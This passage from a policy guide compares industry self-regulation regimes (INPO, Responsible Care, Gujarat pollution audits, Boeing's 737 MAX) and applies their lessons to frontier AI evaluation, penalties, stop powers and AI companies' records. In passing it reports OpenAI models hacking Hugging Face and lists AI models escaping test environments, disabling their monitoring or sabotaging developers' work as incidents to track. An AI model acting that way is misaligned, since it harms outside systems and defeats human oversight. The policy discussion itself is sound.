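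INPO has much more power than a typical trade association. Its teams, which include staff from rival plants, inspect and grade each reactor about every two years. INPO's president reads out the grades at a private meeting of chief executives, so the head of a badly run company hears its poor grade in front of peers. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance costs.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, stands behind INPO. Rees called it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox note that INPO had twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant. In one case, the agency did its own inspection and ordered a shutdown. Embarrassment alone had sometimes failed. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect, until the NRC closed it in 1987 after learning that operators were sleeping on duty.

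In 1980 American reactors produced about 56 percent of the electricity they could have produced at full power, and in 2000 about 88 percent. Emergency shutdowns fell from several per reactor per year in the early 1980s to fewer than one. Rees gives INPO much of the credit for these improvements.

He may be right, but nobody can measure how much of the improvement INPO caused. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger observe that when nearly every company in an industry joins a program at the same time, researchers have no outsiders to compare them with. Owners also had reasons to improve without INPO, because the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island and a reactor that rarely shuts down earns more money.

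The public also has to take much of the story on trust. Rees relied heavily on people inside the industry. INPO keeps its plant reports confidential, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold INPO reports from a citizens' group that had asked for them. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a football-sized hole that both INPO and the NRC had missed. Acid had eaten into the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining.

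### When companies follow through

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, compared companies that had all made a promise, which avoids some of the problems of studying whole industries. Their sample was American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to look for their own violations, report them to the EPA and correct them, usually in return for lower fines. Short and Toffel examined which of these plants then improved their compliance.

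Plants were more likely to follow through on a commitment when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a history of breaking the rules were significantly less likely to follow through.

Inspections helped while threats did not, perhaps because inspections continue after a company signs up. A company that signs under threat may only want the threat to go away, and the pressure ends once it has signed. Continued inspections make it risky to sign and do nothing. An official should therefore be wary of a pledge that a company makes just after an accident or just before a vote, unless somebody will keep checking.

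The finding about habitual offenders is discouraging, since those companies most need to change. Regulators don't pick plants to inspect at random, so part of the pattern may reflect the kinds of plants they inspect. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite had worked out a way to combine the two in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They picture enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, where most cases should end, an inspector explains the problem and asks the company to fix it. If the company refuses, the agency sends a formal warning, then imposes a fine, then prosecutes, and finally suspends or cancels the company's license. If the company starts to cooperate, the agency moves back down the pyramid.

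This system is attractive because the agency doesn't need to know in advance whether a company is honest. Punishing an honest company wastes money and goodwill, and trusting a dishonest one invites abuse. The agency instead starts with a mild request to both. The honest company complies, and the dishonest one reveals itself by stalling and gets a harsher response. The threat of severe penalties makes the mild requests more persuasive, even if the agency hardly ever imposes those penalties.

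Ayres and Braithwaite also described "enforced self-regulation", in which a company writes its own rules, the government approves them, and breaking them is then illegal. California's AI law comes close, but the state doesn't approve a developer's framework before it takes effect. The law also doesn't let the state order a developer to stop, which is the power at the top of the pyramid.

Responsive regulation suits violations that are frequent and individually small, because the agency can learn from how a company reacts. It suits catastrophic risks badly, because the agency can't start with persuasion and wait to see how the company responds if a first violation could kill thousands of people. For those risks, it has to start with stricter measures, such as requiring approval before a company goes ahead.

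Escalation can also be too slow. The European carmakers' case followed the pyramid in a way, moving from a voluntary promise to a law with fines, but nobody had decided in advance what would happen if the industry missed its target. A proposal for AI could set the consequence in law, so that a stricter rule takes effect automatically if developers miss a stated goal by a stated date.

### What the better regimes had in common

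The table compares the four regimes and the earlier British salt program.

| | Responsible Care | European carmakers | British salt targets | Responsibility Deal | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable target | No | Yes, for the industry as a whole | Yes, for each type of food | Rarely | Yes, for each plant |
| Outside data | Emissions reports that companies file with the EPA | Government records of test results | Government surveys and product data | Very little | INPO and NRC inspections |
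| Power to expel or punish | Expulsion, never used in the years studied | None | None | None | Peer pressure, insurance costs, referral to the NRC |
| Credible regulator behind it | For pollution law, but not for the codes | Yes, but slow to act | In part | No | Yes |
| Shared damage from one member's failure | High | Low | Low | Low | Very high |
| Result | No gain on pollution, probably fewer accidents | About two-thirds of the promised cut | Salt intake down by about 15 percent, goal missed | Mostly things already under way | Much better performance, cause uncertain |

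Self-regulation can fail even when one company's misconduct hurts the whole industry. Bhopal gave every chemical company a reason to want its competitors to behave, but Responsible Care still failed to reduce pollution. King and Lenox suggest that the industry was protecting its reputation, which it could improve without polluting less. A fishing community, by contrast, has to limit its catch or it will run out of fish.

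The programs with numerical targets and government data did better than those without, even though neither the carmakers nor the food companies faced a penalty. Clear targets also made it possible to see how far short they fell. INPO is the only regime in the table with real powers over its members and the only one with a reputation for success. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later listed similar features of effective programs: outside pressure to discipline members, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum for revising the rules.

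But the pattern comes from only the five regimes in the table, and five yes-or-no features can combine in 32 ways. Someone who started with a different list of features could probably find a different pattern. For example, industry size would also fit, since INPO had far fewer members than Responsible Care or the Responsibility Deal.

Which cases get studied also depends on what data exist. King and Lenox could study chemical plants only because a law required the plants to publish their emissions, and they thought a similar investigation would be "almost impossible" in many industries. Some programs may work well, or fail badly, without leaving any data. Outsiders who measured results mostly found them disappointing, while the evidence for the best success story, INPO, comes largely from insiders. INPO may have been exceptional, or it may be that nobody has been able to examine it as closely.

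The studies of Responsible Care also can't show whether the program delayed a stricter law for everyone, because they compare members with non-members, and both had to obey the same pollution laws. An official choosing between an industry program and legislation needs a comparison with the baseline, and only the carmakers' case comes close to providing one.

The table therefore can't prove that a new regime will succeed, but it is more useful for spotting a weak one. A program with no measurable target, in which companies report on themselves and nobody can punish them, has the same design as the Responsibility Deal. Its supporters should have to explain why it would turn out differently.

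### How frontier AI compares

Companies looking for a flattering precedent will prefer INPO, and frontier AI does resemble the nuclear power industry in some ways. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so they can watch one another, and a few that stayed out would be noticed. They also share a reputation to some extent. When OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the calls for tougher rules were aimed at all frontier developers. Nash studied American trade associations and found that codes of conduct emerge in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe, and AI companies now face plenty of distrust.

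AI companies share less of the damage from one another's accidents than nuclear utilities did, though. In the 1980s American utilities were mostly local monopolies. An accident in Pennsylvania threatened a utility in Illinois and brought it no new customers. An AI developer whose rival has an embarrassing accident can advertise itself as safer and take the rival's business. With a regulator's approval, the utilities could also pass much of the cost of safety on to their customers, while an AI company that spends an extra month on testing may lose its lead.

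Full membership would also be harder to achieve in AI. INPO covered every commercial reactor in the United States, but an American association of AI developers would leave out the Chinese companies that publish some of the best open-weight models, as well as everyone who modifies those models.

AI has no equivalent of the NRC, because CAISI depends on developers' consent and the states have no power to shut a model down. If a company proposes an INPO for AI, an official should ask which agency would back it and whether that agency could shut a model down.

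King and Lenox point out that antitrust law often limits how far a trade association can punish its members. An industry body for AI would therefore need either a narrow legal exemption or a government agency to impose the punishments.

The most serious gap is in measurement. Researchers could add up and compare emissions from chemical plants because a pound of benzene is the same at every plant, but AI developers have no agreed unit of safety. Two companies that test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon may ask different questions and set different thresholds. By the time outsiders agree on a good test, the developers may have replaced the model.

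Counting disasters won't work either, because the worst ones are so rare. Suppose ten developers operate for five years without a catastrophe, which makes 50 years of experience in all. By a standard statistical rule, the highest rate that this record can't rule out, with 95 percent confidence, is about three divided by the number of years:

3 ÷ 50 = 0.06

So the true risk could still be as high as 6 percent per developer per year, and five years without an incident would be weak evidence that an industry program was working.

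The nuclear industry had the same difficulty because meltdowns are rare. It counted smaller events that can lead to one, such as emergency shutdowns and failures of safety equipment. For AI, the equivalents might include a model escaping a test environment, disabling its monitoring or breaking into another company's computers. Developers would have to report these events under a common definition even when nobody gets hurt, which California's law mostly doesn't require. A proposal that required these reports would help later legislators tell whether its other rules had worked.

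## Fifth step: test the inspection and the penalties

Many businesses choose and pay their own inspectors. Financial audits, food safety certification and most credit ratings work this way, and Illinois's AI audits will too.

An inspector who depends on a company for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody offers a bribe. Competition makes this worse, because a company that expects a bad report can switch to an inspector known for going easy, and stricter inspectors have to relax or lose customers. Competition rewards inspectors for satisfying the companies that hire them, which want to pass, rather than the public, which needs an accurate report.

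Credit ratings provide some evidence of this. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

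The best evidence comes from an experiment that Duflo and her coauthors ran in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 a court-ordered scheme had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. The auditor visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution board.

The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. But the plants hired and paid the auditors, and everyone involved told the researchers that the results were unreliable. Some auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements, since plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common type, cost around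 40,000.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 the researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules for two years and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the real cost and a small profit.
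3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty between the two groups.

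| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | About 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings for soot and dust that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings for soot and dust that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Under the old rules, auditors had reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for soot and dust, but the repeat readings showed that 59 percent exceeded it. The new rules didn't end false reporting, since auditors still reported a suspicious number of plants just inside the limit.

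Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. These firms reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new rules than at the others. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the four economists' research network, gives the reduction as 28 percent. Most of it came from cleaner wastewater at the dirtiest plants. The drop in air pollution was not statistically significant, and neither was the rise in the share of readings within the legal limits. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules also made the average reduction larger. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard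 deviations.

The pollution board kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit, so the dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an honest audit. In the year before the experiment, the board had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten. Duflo and colleagues expected plants to clean up only if the penalties would cost them more than the cleaning. So the same audits would probably have achieved much less if the regulator had no serious penalties to impose.

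The experiment can't show which of the four changes produced the results, because every plant under the new rules got all four. Testing each change separately would have required many more plants. Some of the changes probably depend on one another. If a central fund pays the auditors but plants still choose them, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency. If nobody repeats the readings, an auditor can take both the higher fee and a side payment from the plant.

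Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, while reports from the other plants stayed flat. At plants under the old rules, auditors also became more accurate after one of their clients in that group had a repeat check. But neither comparison was randomized, so these findings are only hints, and an official who copies only the cheapest of the four changes can't count on getting the same result.

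Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015, using software so that officials can't choose them. A companion experiment tested whether more government inspections would help. According to 3ie (2019), a funder of development program evaluations, inspections roughly doubled, from two to four per plant each year, and inspectors cited more violations. But a grant summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, describes the gains in compliance as modest and costly, because the state had to inspect and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up.

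### Boeing's 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft in the United States, but it lets some Boeing employees, known as authorized representatives, check parts of a design. They are supposed to represent the FAA, although Boeing pays their salaries.

The FAA certified the first 737 MAX model in March 2017. Two 737 MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, new software that pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing had let the software rely on a single sensor and had not told pilots that it existed.

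The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes four cases in which authorized representatives failed to represent the FAA. In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as part of an older system, because presenting it as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed. Four representatives also knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, a result the pilot judged catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA.

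In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated activation of MCAS, the problems that later brought down both planes. Boeing didn't address the concerns properly, and the representative didn't take them to the FAA. In an internal Boeing survey that year, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

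The FAA's own staff didn't make up for these failures. The committee found that FAA managers had overruled their technical experts and sided with Boeing on several safety questions, including lightning protection on another plane. In March 2016 FAA officials let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual without knowing that Boeing had just approved a more powerful version.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote this report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But other inquiries also found serious problems. The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that weaknesses in the process led to "a significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The Senate Commerce Committee, in an inquiry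 that began under a Republican chairman, found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA tests of pilots' reaction times during recertification after the crashes. Congress later passed bipartisan reforms, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Statements on DOT Inspector General's Second Report* (2021).

Delegation still has advantages. The FAA could hardly employ enough engineers to check every part of every plane, and flying in the United States became extremely safe over decades when manufacturers' employees did much of this work. An AI regulator may also need help from developers' staff. If it does, the law should require anyone who certifies a model to report safety concerns directly to the regulator, and should protect them from retaliation. Several people at Boeing knew about the dangers of MCAS, but none had a clear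 duty to tell the government everything they knew.

### Choices for AI evaluators

In 2026, independent evaluation of frontier AI is still a small field that includes research groups such as METR and Apollo Research, along with some consulting firms. Developers decide which evaluators to invite, and CAISI also needs their consent. No American law in force yet requires a frontier developer to hire an outside evaluator, so legislators can decide how the market will work before it becomes established.

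Licensing would let a regulator exclude evaluators who lack the skills or have a financial stake in a developer, and remove those who do bad work. It also costs money and time, and strict requirements could shut out small research groups in favor of large accounting firms. A license wouldn't remove the incentive to be lenient, which Gujarat's auditors had even though they were all certified.

If a regulator assigned the evaluators, developers could not pick a lenient one. Random assignment is harder for AI than it was for pollution audits in Gujarat, because an expert on biological weapons may know little about cyberattacks, but the regulator could draw at random from the evaluators qualified for each test. Developers may reasonably object to an evaluator that has just worked for a competitor, so the law would need confidentiality rules and perhaps a limited right to refuse.

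Pooled funding would also stop developers from paying their evaluators directly. Each developer could pay into a common fund in proportion to its revenue, and the fund would pay evaluators enough to cover the cost of the work. An official can compare the price of an evaluation with the cost of the computing and expert time it needs. If the price is much lower, the evaluator is probably skipping some tests, as in Gujarat. Guaranteed pay can make evaluators lazy, so the fund should also pay a second team to repeat some of the tests. This might be easier than revisiting a factory, since the second team can test exactly the same version of a model. But the regulator would have to confirm that the developer releases that version to the public.

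An evaluator also needs enough access. It may learn from the public version of a chatbot only that the model refuses to discuss a dangerous virus. It needs a version without those refusals to find out what the model could do for someone who got past them. It may also need the model's written reasoning, the results of the developer's own tests, models that the company uses only internally, and several weeks to work. Wider access makes it easier for someone to steal a model or its secrets. Evaluators can reduce this risk by working on the developer's premises, as Illinois allows, but a developer shouldn't be able to use security as a reason to withhold a bad result.

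The evaluator should be free to publish its conclusions. If the developer can veto publication, the public will mostly hear about the tests that went well. Some details should stay secret, such as instructions for making a weapon or an unfixed security flaw. A reasonable rule would require the evaluator to send the full report to the regulator and publish a summary. The developer could ask the regulator to remove dangerous details from the summary but could not change the conclusions.

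Government testers don't have to win customers, and they can use classified information about weapons. But they usually can't match the salaries at AI companies, their budgets depend on politicians, and their managers may side with an important national company, as the FAA's did with Boeing. A small government team could still repeat a sample of the private evaluators' tests, which would take fewer people than testing every model from scratch.

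### Regulatory markets

A more ambitious proposal would turn private evaluators into regulators. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) suggest that the government should decide what results it wants and license several private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one, but could choose which and could switch. The regulators would write detailed requirements, and would monitor and, with the government's permission, fine the companies that hire them.

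For example, the government might want high confidence that frontier models won't help terrorists make biological weapons. An expert group would license private regulators whose tests could provide that confidence, and would keep checking their work. They would compete on price and efficiency, but the government would hold them all to the same safety goal. A regulator that failed to meet it could lose its license.

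Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be a customer in this market. They argue that government can't develop testing technology as fast as companies develop AI, and that a market would attract investment and skilled people. They also object to leaving the choices to industry standards bodies, because voters can't hold those bodies accountable.

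One objection to private regulators is that AI companies would choose the most lenient one. Hadfield and Clark discuss the credit rating agencies whose unreliable ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. Those agencies had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their errors. Hadfield and Clark also blame underfunded FAA oversight for the problems at Boeing. They argue that the government must inspect the private regulators and be willing to revoke their licenses. Supervising five or ten regulators should be easier than supervising a thousand AI companies, and each regulator would have a reason to expose a competitor that cheated.

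This answer works better for some risks than for others. If self-driving cars overseen by one private regulator have twice as many accidents as those overseen by the others, the government will notice. But AI-assisted biological attacks are too rare for the government to compare regulators by how many they prevented, so regulators could compete on leniency for years before anyone found out. Hadfield and Clark also acknowledge that competition may fail if only two or three companies develop a particular type of AI, since each private regulator needs several customers and must be able to survive losing one. Not many more companies than that develop frontier AI.

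The government could keep most of the proposal but have a public agency assign private regulators to developers, instead of letting developers choose their own. The regulators could still compete to invent better tests, and the more accurate ones could earn more work.

### When breaking the rule pays

Honest inspections won't change much if a company can profit from failing them. Let G be what the company gains by breaking a rule, p the chance that the government detects and punishes the violation, and F the penalty. A company that cares only about money will break the rule if

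G > p × F

Suppose the required tests would delay a model's release at a cost of $500 million, and the company has a 50 percent chance of getting caught if it skips them. The table compares a fixed fine of $10 million with a fine of 2 percent of the company's $30 billion annual revenue.

| | Fixed fine | Fine of 2% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Fine if caught | $10 million | $600 million |
| Expected fine | $5 million | $300 million |
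| Gain from skipping the tests | $500 million | $500 million |
| Expected profit from the violation | $495 million | $200 million |

Neither fine deters the company. The larger one would deter it if the chance of detection rose above 83 percent, but the $10 million fine wouldn't even if detection were certain. With a 50 percent chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $1 billion.

The state AI laws set maximum fines of $1 million to $3 million, so a company would have to commit hundreds of violations before its fines reached $1 billion. The $1 million a day in the Obernolte–Trahan draft would take almost three years to reach that amount.

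Companies have other reasons to obey the law. A violation can drive away customers and employees, lead to lawsuits or alarm investors, so the formula probably exaggerates the temptation to break the rules. But a company that expects to lose a race with its competitors may value an early release at far more than $500 million. The chance of detection could also be well below 50 percent for a violation that occurs entirely inside the company, such as running a dangerous model without the required protections.

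### Why a regulator needs the power to stop a model

A regulator with stop power can take away the gain as well as impose a fine. Suppose it discovers the skipped tests right away and suspends the model until the company completes them. The company then keeps its gain only if nobody catches it, so breaking the rule pays if

(1 − p) × G > p × F

With the same numbers, the left side is $250 million and the expected fine of 2 percent of revenue is $300 million, so the violation is no longer profitable. It would still be profitable with the $10 million fine, or with a suspension and no fine. In this example, deterring the company takes both stop power and a large fine. Better detection also helps, because the company keeps more of its gain if the regulator takes months to notice.

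The power to stop a developer is also useful because fines come too late to prevent a disaster. A developer worth $20 billion can't pay for $200 billion of damage, and money can't undo a pandemic. For open-weight models, the regulator has to act before release.

A regulator could stop a model without banning it, by delaying its release, switching off one dangerous ability, restricting it to customers that the developer has checked, or limiting its use inside the company. The European Union's AI Act, for example, lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

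A regulator that has the power to act may not use it in time. The FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX after the first crash, but it waited until three days after the second, when China, the European Union and Canada had already acted.

### Who should have to prove what

Rules that let a regulator stop a product also need to say who must prove whether it is safe. In the United States, a company must show the FDA that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. Companies can usually sell dietary supplements without doing this, and the FDA has to show that a supplement is unsafe before removing it. In 1997 the FDA proposed limits on ephedra, a weight-loss supplement linked to heart attacks and strokes, but it did not ban ephedra until 2004.

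For the most dangerous abilities of AI models, the developer should have to produce the evidence. If the government had to prove the danger, it might need documents that only the developer holds.

Mistakes in the two directions also have very different costs. Suppose that stopping a model for a few months would cost $500 million, and that a catastrophe would cost $50 billion. Stopping the model is then worthwhile if it prevents a catastrophe whose probability is greater than

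$500 million ÷ $50 billion = 1 percent

In an ordinary civil case, the side with the burden of proof must show that its claim is more than 50 percent likely to be true. If the government had to meet that standard, a model with a 10 percent chance of causing the catastrophe could stay on the market, even though the expected damage would be $5 billion.

Developers have good arguments too. Nobody can prove that a general-purpose model is safe in every use, so a law that demanded such proof would ban all such models. Delays also hurt people who would have benefited from the model, such as security teams who need it to find flaws before criminals do, or patients. And since nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe, a regulator could justify almost any order by imagining a large enough disaster.

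A fair rule would therefore require evidence that the developer can produce. Before release, the developer could be required to show that it ran specified tests and that the results stayed below published thresholds. After release, the regulator could be required to show reasonable grounds for concern, such as a failed test or a serious incident. It could then suspend the model for perhaps 30 days while the developer tries to show that it has fixed the problem. For ordinary risks, such as bad tax advice, the government should have to prove its case before it restricts anything.

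### How a government could abuse the power

Governments have used licensing powers against their critics. In 1972, during the Watergate scandal, President Richard Nixon said on tape that the Washington Post would have trouble renewing its television licenses. Some of his associates later joined challenges to the licenses of the company's two Florida stations. The stations kept their licenses, but only after an expensive fight.

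An AI stop power would tempt politicians in similar ways. They could threaten a developer whose chatbot gives answers they dislike, or one that refuses to work for the military. They could also delay a model to help a competitor with better political connections. A developer with billions of dollars at stake might give in without any formal order, so the public might never learn about the threat.

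Refusing to create a stop power doesn't remove this danger, because the government can use other laws to the same end. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market with export controls. A law made for AI could set limits that those controls lacked. It could list the dangers that justify an order, such as help with biological weapons, and rule out a model's political opinions as grounds for one. It could also require technical staff to put their findings in writing, make each order expire unless the agency renews it, and give the developer a hearing before a judge within days.

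Companies will ask for some of these protections and should get them, but an official should check that the protections don't make the power useless. If an appeal automatically suspends the order, for instance, a developer can keep selling a dangerous model until the case ends, which may take years. The order should normally stay in force during a fast appeal, and a judge should be able to lift it early if the agency's evidence is weak.

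## Sixth step: weigh the company's own record

Even a well-drafted law leaves some decisions to companies, such as where to set the danger thresholds in California's law. An official therefore has to decide how far to trust the company behind a proposal, and its past conduct is usually better evidence than its statements.

### Cheap and costly support

A maker of bad washing machines can advertise them as heavily as a maker of good ones, but it can't afford to offer a ten-year warranty, so economists call the warranty a costly signal. Public support for AI safety rules is usually more like the advertising. A company that only wants to protect itself will often endorse a popular bill, just as a company that wants safer AI would, because refusing would look bad.

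Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much the cost matters. Suppose an official starts from even odds that a company is sincere, meaning that it would accept some loss to reduce harm, or self-protective. Let s be the share of sincere companies that would take a certain step, and p the share of self-protective ones. Once the company has taken the step, the probability that it is sincere is

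s ÷ (s + p)

If 90 percent of sincere companies and 60 percent of self-protective ones would endorse a bill, an endorsement gives

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60 percent

If 50 percent of sincere companies and 10 percent of self-protective ones would take some expensive step, taking it gives

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.1) = 83 percent

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real shares. With these numbers, the official also learns more from a refusal to endorse than from an endorsement, because a refusal lowers the probability that the company is sincere to 20 percent. Not taking the expensive step lowers it only to 36 percent, because half of the sincere companies wouldn't take that step either.

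It can be hard to tell whether a step hurt the company that took it. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at the end of November 2026, Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks and moved more than 100 employees to safety work. But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. If investors reward a delay, self-protective companies have a reason to delay too. If 40 percent of self-protective companies would delay, instead of 10 percent, the probability that the company is sincere drops from 83 to 56 percent.

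The rise in the shares doesn't prove that the delay cost nothing, since Anthropic could still lose customers to competitors during those six weeks. But the delay also helped the company make a political case. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei revealed the delay in an essay calling for legislation.

An earlier delay is stronger evidence. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away companies under Chinese control. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), Anthropic had trained the model by February 2026 but offered it only to a few partners, for cyber defense, until its safeguards were ready in June. Four months is a long time in this industry, and no law required the wait. Still,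 a purely selfish company might also have hesitated to release a powerful hacking tool without safeguards, for fear of lawsuits.

Similarly, OpenAI spent about six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023, when no American law required any testing.

Companies choose which sacrifices to publicize, and a company can give up four months on one model while still speeding up overall, so an official should look at the rest of its conduct too. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode published a list that included Anthropic's huge purchases of computing power and its growing use of Claude, its own model, to do AI research. Amodei replied with a list of Anthropic's sacrifices. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier.

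### Has the company kept its promises?

In 2023 the White House collected eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how well 16 companies had kept them. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a program to detect threats from its own staff. Two researchers separately scored each company on each question, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed 76 percent of the time and settled disagreements with their coauthors.

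The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Meta scored 67 percent, and Apple came last with 13. The companies did worst at protecting model weights, the numerical parameters that a thief would need to copy a model. They averaged 17 percent on that commitment, and eleven scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that they shared non-public information with the government.

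These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company might protect its models well but say little about how, sometimes for good security reasons. Other scores were too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated sound and images, but several of them made no models that produce either. Meta earned a child protection point for working with child safety groups, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

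The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anyone's behavior. Every company met the criterion for reporting what its models can do, but they might have done this anyway because it is good marketing. England's Responsibility Deal had the same weakness.

Newer trackers cover later promises. The Midas Project tracks the safety frameworks that companies agreed to publish at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, grades companies on their safety practices more broadly. In its December 2025 edition, the institute gave its highest grade, a C+, to Anthropic and OpenAI. Graders with strong views may mark harshly, so an official should read the evidence behind a grade before quoting it.

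One specific promise can be more informative than an average. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI. Less than a year later it dissolved the team responsible for that research, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that much. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the safety documentation it had led governments to expect, then published some of it weeks later.

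Anthropic now publishes safety goals with target dates. One was to build an internal system that finds ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was specific enough for an outsider to check, but Anthropic both set it and judged whether it was met.

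### Has it rewritten them?

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in 2023, was the first framework of its kind, and many others copied it. Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026. The comparison below draws on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund at the research organization GovAI.

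| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous model without adequate protections | Pause development and release, unless a rival was close to the same abilities without equivalent protections | Delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its close rivals have strong protections |
| Security against theft by governments | Anthropic's own commitment for more capable models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
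| Existing protections against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Required whatever rivals do |
| AI that automates AI research | Extra duties once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | Duties begin only when AI doubles the pace of progress |
| Public reports on overall risk | No regular report | Every three to six months, including some models used only inside the company |

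Anthropic mainly argued that one company can't keep the world safe by stopping alone, because if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements.

Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but later thought the change might be an improvement. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and the old exception for careless rivals had always made the promise conditional. They preferred an honest weaker policy to a strict one that the company wouldn't follow. But they worried that other companies would weaken their own promises without adding similar reports. Mowshowitz was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing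 that the company had broken promises that many people had based important decisions on.

The timing of a revision can help an official judge it. A change made long before a promise takes effect looks more like learning than one made just as the promise is about to become burdensome. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), the company narrowed its security standard in May 2025 to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It first applied that standard the same month. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that its newest model had not reached the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out was becoming harder. Two weeks later, the company removed the threshold in version 3.0.

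Neither case proves bad faith. Anthropic disclosed both changes, and on February 10 it also published a report on the risk that the new model might sabotage its developers' work, one of the main dangers the threshold was meant to address. But both changes made the policy easier to satisfy shortly before it would have required more.

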